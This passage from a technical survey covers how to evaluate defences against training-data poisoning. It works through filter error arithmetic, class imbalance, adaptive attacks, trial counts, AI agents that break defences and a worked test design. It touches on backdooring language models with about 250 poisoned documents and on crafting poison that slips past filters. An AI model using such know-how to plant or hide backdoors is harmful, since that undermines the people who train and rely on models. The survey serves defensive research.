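The table applies these formulas to a filter with 96% recall and a 5% false positive rate. These rates are illustrative but close to those in Pan and colleagues' tests, where Confusion Training detected 96.6% of the ISSBA poison and flagged 4.4% of the clean images.

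| Data set | Poisoned | Poison left | Clean examples lost | Poison among discarded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images | 2,500 | 100 | 2,375 | 50% |
| 10 million documents | 250 | 10 | about 500,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 billion documents | 250 | 10 | about 50 million | 0.0005% |

In the 10-million-document case, the filter discards about 2,080 clean documents for each poisoned one. Checking every discarded document by hand would be too expensive, since at one minute each it would take over 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. For half the discarded documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0024%, or one clean document in 42,000.

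The filter may still be worth using, but the number of poisoned examples it leaves matters more than the share it finds. In the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor and 100 were not, so an attack cut from 250 documents to 10 would probably fail. The attacker would need to plant 6,250 documents, 25 times as many, for 250 to get through the filter. In the image example, however, the same filter leaves 100 poisoned images, and Pan and colleagues found that a little over 30 could keep a backdoor working.

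This calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same 4% chance of getting through. An adaptive attacker would find out which kind of document gets through and write only that kind, so the filter's recall could be much lower than it was on older attacks. The number of clean documents lost hardly depends on the attacker. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, filtering a larger collection discards more clean text to remove the same 240 poisoned documents.

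A defender could lose fewer clean documents by discarding only documents that two filters both flag. If the filters' errors were independent, this would leave about 20 poisoned documents and discard only 25,000 clean ones. But two filters often make the same errors, because if one flags a clean document for being unusual, the other is likely to flag it too.

### Rare but honest examples

Most of these filters measure how far an example is from what is common in the data. Large groups dominate the data, so legitimate examples from small groups tend to be far from the centre and have few close neighbours. Their training loss is also often high, because the model has fewer such examples to learn from. Many filters use these same signs to detect poison, so rare legitimate examples are among the first they remove.

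An overall false positive rate can hide the effect on a small group. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million documents are in a little-used language. A filter could discard all of them and about 4% of the rest, and its false positive rate would still be 5%. If the model's accuracy on that language then fell from 90% to 50%, its accuracy on a test set with the same mix of languages would fall by only 0.4 points.

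Lin and colleagues tested how well filters work with small classes by shrinking nine of the ten digit classes in MNIST. They made the poison by adding a trigger to images from the small classes and labelling them as the large class. Each cell gives the share of poison found, followed by the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Largest class compared with smallest | Activation clustering | ASSET | Scale-Up |
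|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 times | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100% / 56.8% |
| 100 times | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100% / 84.3% |
| 200 times | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

As the imbalance grew, ASSET and Scale-Up at first flagged more and more clean images, but at the most extreme imbalance all three filters found almost nothing. Lin and colleagues explain that the large class dominates the statistics these filters rely on, while the small classes have too few examples for reliable estimates. Such imbalances occur in medical data, where healthy cases can outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to one. The table does not show which clean images the filters flagged, so it doesn't directly measure the loss of rare ones.

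Average clean accuracy may not show the effect of discarding unusual examples. In Pan and colleagues' supervised tests, it was 94.1% without a defence and 92.6% after Confusion Training, which had discarded 5.0% of the clean images. The drop seems small, but it is averaged over ten equally common classes. The culling experiments come closer to measuring the loss of unusual examples. When Lee, Lee and colleagues removed the 10% of images that were hardest for a network, its clean accuracy fell in every comparison.

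Losing rare examples may also make a model easier to attack. Lin and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned images did more damage when the classes were less balanced. A filter that shrinks small classes further could therefore make any poison it misses more damaging, although Lin and colleagues did not test this.

Koh and colleagues' filters set a separate threshold for each class, which limits how much of any one class they can remove. But this does not protect small groups within a class, such as photographs of a rare breed among those labelled "dog", unless the defender can identify the group's members.

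## What a general test would require

Many of the defences described so far did well in their designers' tests but failed against other attacks or with other data or training methods. A test of generality has to avoid the choices that made those early results misleading. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is the main published guidance. It concerns adversarial examples, but much of it also applies to poisoning.

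Carlini and colleagues ask designers to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the claim that a defence works. Before testing a general sanitizer, designers also have to name the data and training methods it should work for and set the limits that define success. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist blindly, since a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

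### Unseen attacks and frozen settings

The AutoDetect filter measured squares as wide as the patches in its main test, and it did little better than guessing on smaller patches. Designers can fit a filter to its test attacks without any bad faith, by trying several versions and keeping the one that stops the attacks they have. The filter's score on those attacks then overstates how well it would stop others, so somebody else should choose the test attacks and reveal them only once the design is finished.

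Extra attacks add little to a test if they resemble one another. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that are hidden in different places. For example, the WaNet attack is hard to see in a picture but easy to detect in the network's features, while the Adap-Blend attack is the opposite. Only nine of the 183 papers in their survey reported how well the test attacks were hidden. For defences that claim general robustness, Carlini and colleagues also suggest some tests that are easy to run, such as rotated pictures and increasing amounts of random noise, which the designers must not train on.

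The designers must also freeze the filter's settings before testing it on new data. A threshold may change from one data set to the next if a fixed rule computes it without examples of the attack, as in TraceGuard. Choosing the threshold that gives the lowest attack success on each data set would use information no real defender has. Comparisons with older filters also need a consistent rule for choosing settings. Abad and colleagues advise either using default settings for every defence or tuning each one with equal effort.

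### Telling a strong attacker from a weak one

DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack fell from about 70% to almost zero without any change to the defence. Such reversals are common. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown that more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples are ineffective.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested thirteen defences. For each one, the researchers looked for possible weaknesses and built an attack to exploit them. They conclude that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test behind it, not that the underlying techniques are worthless. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises tests of language-model defences that reuse fixed lists of old attacks or run generic automated attacks with little computing power. Human experts still routinely succeed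 where the automated attacks fail.

When an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be poor. Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that help to separate the two cases:

- An attack that improves its noise over many steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who sees only its answers.
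- With no limit on the noise, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the picture with one of something else.
- The attack should work on a similar model without the defence, and a newly invented attack should work on a defence that others have already broken.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) adds that an attack tailored to a defence should be stronger than the untailored version. This casts doubt on a preliminary result in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Prompt injection hides an attacker's instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The paper reports that attack success against one defence fell from 4.2% to 2.6% when the attack was tailored to it, and treats this as a sign of robustness. The drop could be chance, since there were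 only three runs, but a tailored attack that does no better than the original may also have been poorly tailored.

A usual check for adversarial examples is that a larger noise limit should never reduce the attack's success. This check needs changing for poisoning, because more poison can make an attack easier to detect. TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison in resampled data with less than 5% poison, but at 20% it found enough to reduce attack success to 4.0%. An attacker allowed to poison 20% would do better to use less. A test should therefore try several amounts of poison up to the limit and judge the defence by the most successful one.

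### Undefended runs and other controls

Every cell of the test needs a run of the attack with no defence in place. In one of TraceGuard's 19 configurations, the CorruptEncoder attack succeeded only 0.02% of the time before filtering, so a low success rate afterwards is not evidence that the filter worked. Li and colleagues treat that configuration as a control for this reason.

How well an attack works without a defence also depends on the model. Draganov and colleagues trained three further models on data that secretly promoted Ronald Reagan. The attack's success rate was 6% for Gemma 4, 74% for Llama 3.1 and 96% for Qwen3. Testing a filter only on Gemma 4 would show little about the filter, because the attack rarely succeeds on that model even without one. The test therefore needs several architectures. It should also vary the training method, because filters that work when a network trains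 from scratch can fail in transfer learning.

A designer who claims that a defence works across kinds of data should test it on at least one data set of something other than images. Carlini and colleagues suggest audio as the easiest comparison, because sound, like a picture, consists of many nearly continuous numbers. Text is harder because words are discrete. A designer who doesn't want to test other kinds of data can limit the claim to images.

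The test should include runs without an attack to measure how much the filter reduces performance when there is nothing to defend against. In Abad and colleagues' survey, only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy. The test should also report accuracy losses for small groups, since the average can hide them.

Another control is to discard the same number of examples at random, as Li and colleagues did for TraceGuard, because a smaller training set alone might weaken the attack. Random removal also discards some poison, so it is a fairer comparison than removing nothing.

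A general test would need to judge defences by attack success after retraining, because filters have sometimes found most of the poison without stopping the attack, or stopped it after finding less than half. TraceGuard removed 90% of the poison in CBV, a clean-label backdoor attack, yet the attack's measured success rose from 4.4% to 6.8%. Detection rates are still useful for explaining the result.

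### Targets that are easy to poison

A targeted attack may work much better on some inputs than on others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes as each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 combinations. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, and they trained eight networks for each combination. The average success rate was 78.9%, but the attack succeeded in all eight runs for 58.7% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of the runs for 17.4%.

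To predict which pictures are vulnerable, they trained networks on clean data and recorded how often each picture got the right label during training. With $M$ networks and $N$ passes over the data, the score is

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x)=y\},$$

where $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after pass $n$ and $y$ is the correct label. EPA stands for "ergodic prediction accuracy". They used 100 networks and 40 passes, so a picture that got the right label 3,000 times out of 4,000 scores 0.75. Among the aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 93.8% of the time on the 50 pictures with the lowest scores and 47.3% on the 50 with the highest.

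Some low-scoring pictures would get the attacker's label without any poison, which exaggerates the difference but does not explain all of it. In a test that tried to make a network label aeroplanes as birds, Xu and colleagues chose lower-scoring pictures that the finished network still classified correctly with over 98% confidence. The attack succeeded on these 90.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for high-scoring pictures. A network's final confidence is therefore a poor guide to which pictures are safe.

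Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets because they want to know how good the attacks are. A test of a defence needs to report success on the easiest targets instead, since an attacker who can choose the target would pick one of those. If the attacker needs one particular target, average success across targets is more informative.

Attack success can differ more between targets when little poison remains. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack on pictures of dogs succeeded 96.3% of the time on high-scoring targets and 98.8% on low-scoring ones. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. A filter that removed nine tenths of the poison might therefore protect most dog pictures but leave the easiest targets vulnerable.

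The score does not work on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching aimed at one label succeeded 65.6% of the time on the highest-scoring pictures and 25.0% on the lowest-scoring ones, the opposite of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images. On such data, testers would have to find the weak targets by attacking them.

Averaging over attacks causes a similar problem. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half the test pictures, but on different halves. Reporting them separately gives 50% accuracy under either attack, yet an attacker who can choose between them fools the model every time. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each input before averaging:

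$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\min_{a\in A} f(a(x)),$$

where $f(a(x))$ is 1 if the model is right about input $x$ under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise.

### How many runs are enough

An attack that fails in all 30 independent trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 30 failures is $(1-p)^{30}$, which equals 5% when $p=1-0.05^{1/30}$. With only eight trials per target, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the rate could be as high as 31% even if every trial failed.

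The table shows how many trials are needed to rule out a given success rate at 95% confidence.

| True rate to rule out | Trials if none may succeed | Trials if one may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

The trials have to be independent. Showing one trained network 10,000 test pictures with a trigger added measures the attack success rate on that network precisely, but it is only one trial of the filter. Each new trial needs freshly poisoned data, another round of filtering and a newly trained network. For a backdoor, testers can count a trial as a success for the attacker if the attack success rate exceeds a fixed limit, such as the 20% that Pan and colleagues used.

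### What shared benchmarks fixed

Readers can't compare results if every paper uses its own set-up. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) addressed this for attacks by testing them on the same data, networks and amounts of poison. Xu and colleagues took their attacks from it. But a benchmark of attacks does not show which filters work, and averaging over its targets would still hide which targets are easy.

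BackdoorBench compares defences by running them in a common framework. Abad and colleagues note that it covers only 12 defences and a limited range of threat models. It also leaves out adaptive attacks, which are difficult to standardise because each one has to be designed for a particular defence. A general test can therefore take its ordinary attacks and controls from a fixed benchmark, but it also needs someone to try to break each new filter.

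Published scores also go out of date. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that future comparisons should use 80%. They estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Re-testing is difficult partly because old code often doesn't run. *AutoAdvExBench* reports getting code to work for only 46 of 211 papers on defences against adversarial examples. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

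### Testing by AI agents

AI agents could make re-testing much less work. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an agent can produce adversarial examples when given a defence's code. It contains 51 defence implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones written for teaching. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy. The table combines results from the first version of the paper with later figures from the published version.

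| Agent | Teaching versions broken | Research versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

In the first version of the paper, the cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Agents' success on the teaching versions did not reliably predict their success on research code. In the paper's first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an old release of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. A defence could therefore survive for reasons unrelated to security. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

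Later work has moved to language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper argues that every defence should face at least this kind of automated testing. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically adapts prompt injections to a given agent and defence. It tested ten defences, including some filters, and several still gave protection, especially those built into the system around the model.

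An automated attack can also be too weak to reveal much. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, tried AutoDojo with one combination of benchmark and model. AutoDojo did little better than the original attacks, so the paper left it out of its adaptive tests. A failed automated attack is therefore only weak evidence for a defence, although one that succeeds with little effort is good evidence against it. None of these systems tests filters for training data, where each attempt would also require retraining a model.

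### A worked design

Suppose a designer claims that a filter protects classifiers of photographs, speech and text from an attacker who knows how the filter works and can poison up to 1% of the training set. A test could use CIFAR-100, 100 classes from ImageNet, spoken commands and film reviews. On each of these four data sets, the testers would train one network from scratch and fine-tune another with a different architecture, giving eight settings.

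Each setting would face five attacks: a backdoor with wrong labels, a clean-label backdoor, a targeted attack, an indiscriminate attack and an adaptive attack built for the filter being tested. That makes 40 combinations of setting and attack. The filter's designer would not know which published attacks the testers had chosen. The testers would aim the targeted attacks at the inputs that are easiest to poison.

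| Purpose | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, filter and retrain | 40 cells × 46 | 1,840 |
| Attack without a filter | 40 cells × 10 | 400 |
| Attack with equal random removal | 40 cells × 10 | 400 |
| No attack, with and without the filter | 8 settings × 2 × 10 | 160 |
| Developing the adaptive attacks | 8 settings × 50 | 400 |
| Total | | 3,200 |

Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took just over 170 days of computing, or about 1.5 hours each. At that rate, 3,200 runs would take 4,800 hours, or ten days on 20 graphics processors. Making the poison would take extra time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, two transfer-learning attacks took 40 and 100 seconds, while a third took more than an hour. The adaptive attacks would also need skilled people, whose time could cost more than the computing.

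The filter would pass a cell if the attack succeeded in at most one of the 46 trials. For the indiscriminate attack, success could mean adding more than two percentage points of error. In every setting, the filter would also have to keep any loss of clean accuracy to two points or less and discard no more than 5% of the clean data and 10% of any known group. These limits are illustrative, and a hospital with few records might set stricter ones. A cell would count as untested rather than passed if the attack failed in most of the unfiltered runs or most of the runs with random removal.

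A general filter has to pass every cell that counts. If an attack's true success rate were 10% or more in any one of them, the filter would have less than a 5% chance of passing the whole test. Allowing one successful attack per cell makes the test fairer to good filters. If the true rate were one in 1,000 in every cell, a filter would have about a 96% chance of passing all 40. With 30 trials per cell and no successful attacks allowed, it would have only a 30% chance.

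### What passing would show

A single failed cell would refute the claim, since the filter is supposed to work for every attack and setting in the stated classes. Passing every cell is weaker evidence, because the 95% confidence applies only to new trials of the attacks in the test. The 40 cells are not a random sample of everything an attacker could do, so that confidence doesn't extend to attacks invented later. Even random sampling would miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, and an attacker would look for that fault deliberately.

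If capable people who know how the filter works repeatedly fail to evade it, that gives some confidence that it will stop untried attacks, particularly if their attacks pass the checks for strength. An explanation of why evading the filter weakens an attack gives more confidence, if experiments support it. Neither rules out a better attack, so testers should report the date of any pass and repeat the adaptive part of the test as attacks improve.

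A certificate can cover attacks nobody has thought of, but only within its budget. Carlini and colleagues add that most such proofs apply only to a particular set of inputs. The 500-group voting certificate for CIFAR-10, for example, extends only to 0.5% poison. Below that, a defender could rely on the certificate for the images it covers, then use experiments to study the rest of the range up to 1%.

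The design above would also provide little evidence about pretraining a language model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents for their backdoor, far below 1% of the data, and each independent trial at that scale would require pretraining another model. Testers could run many trials on small models, but they would then have to show that the filter's protection carries over to large ones.
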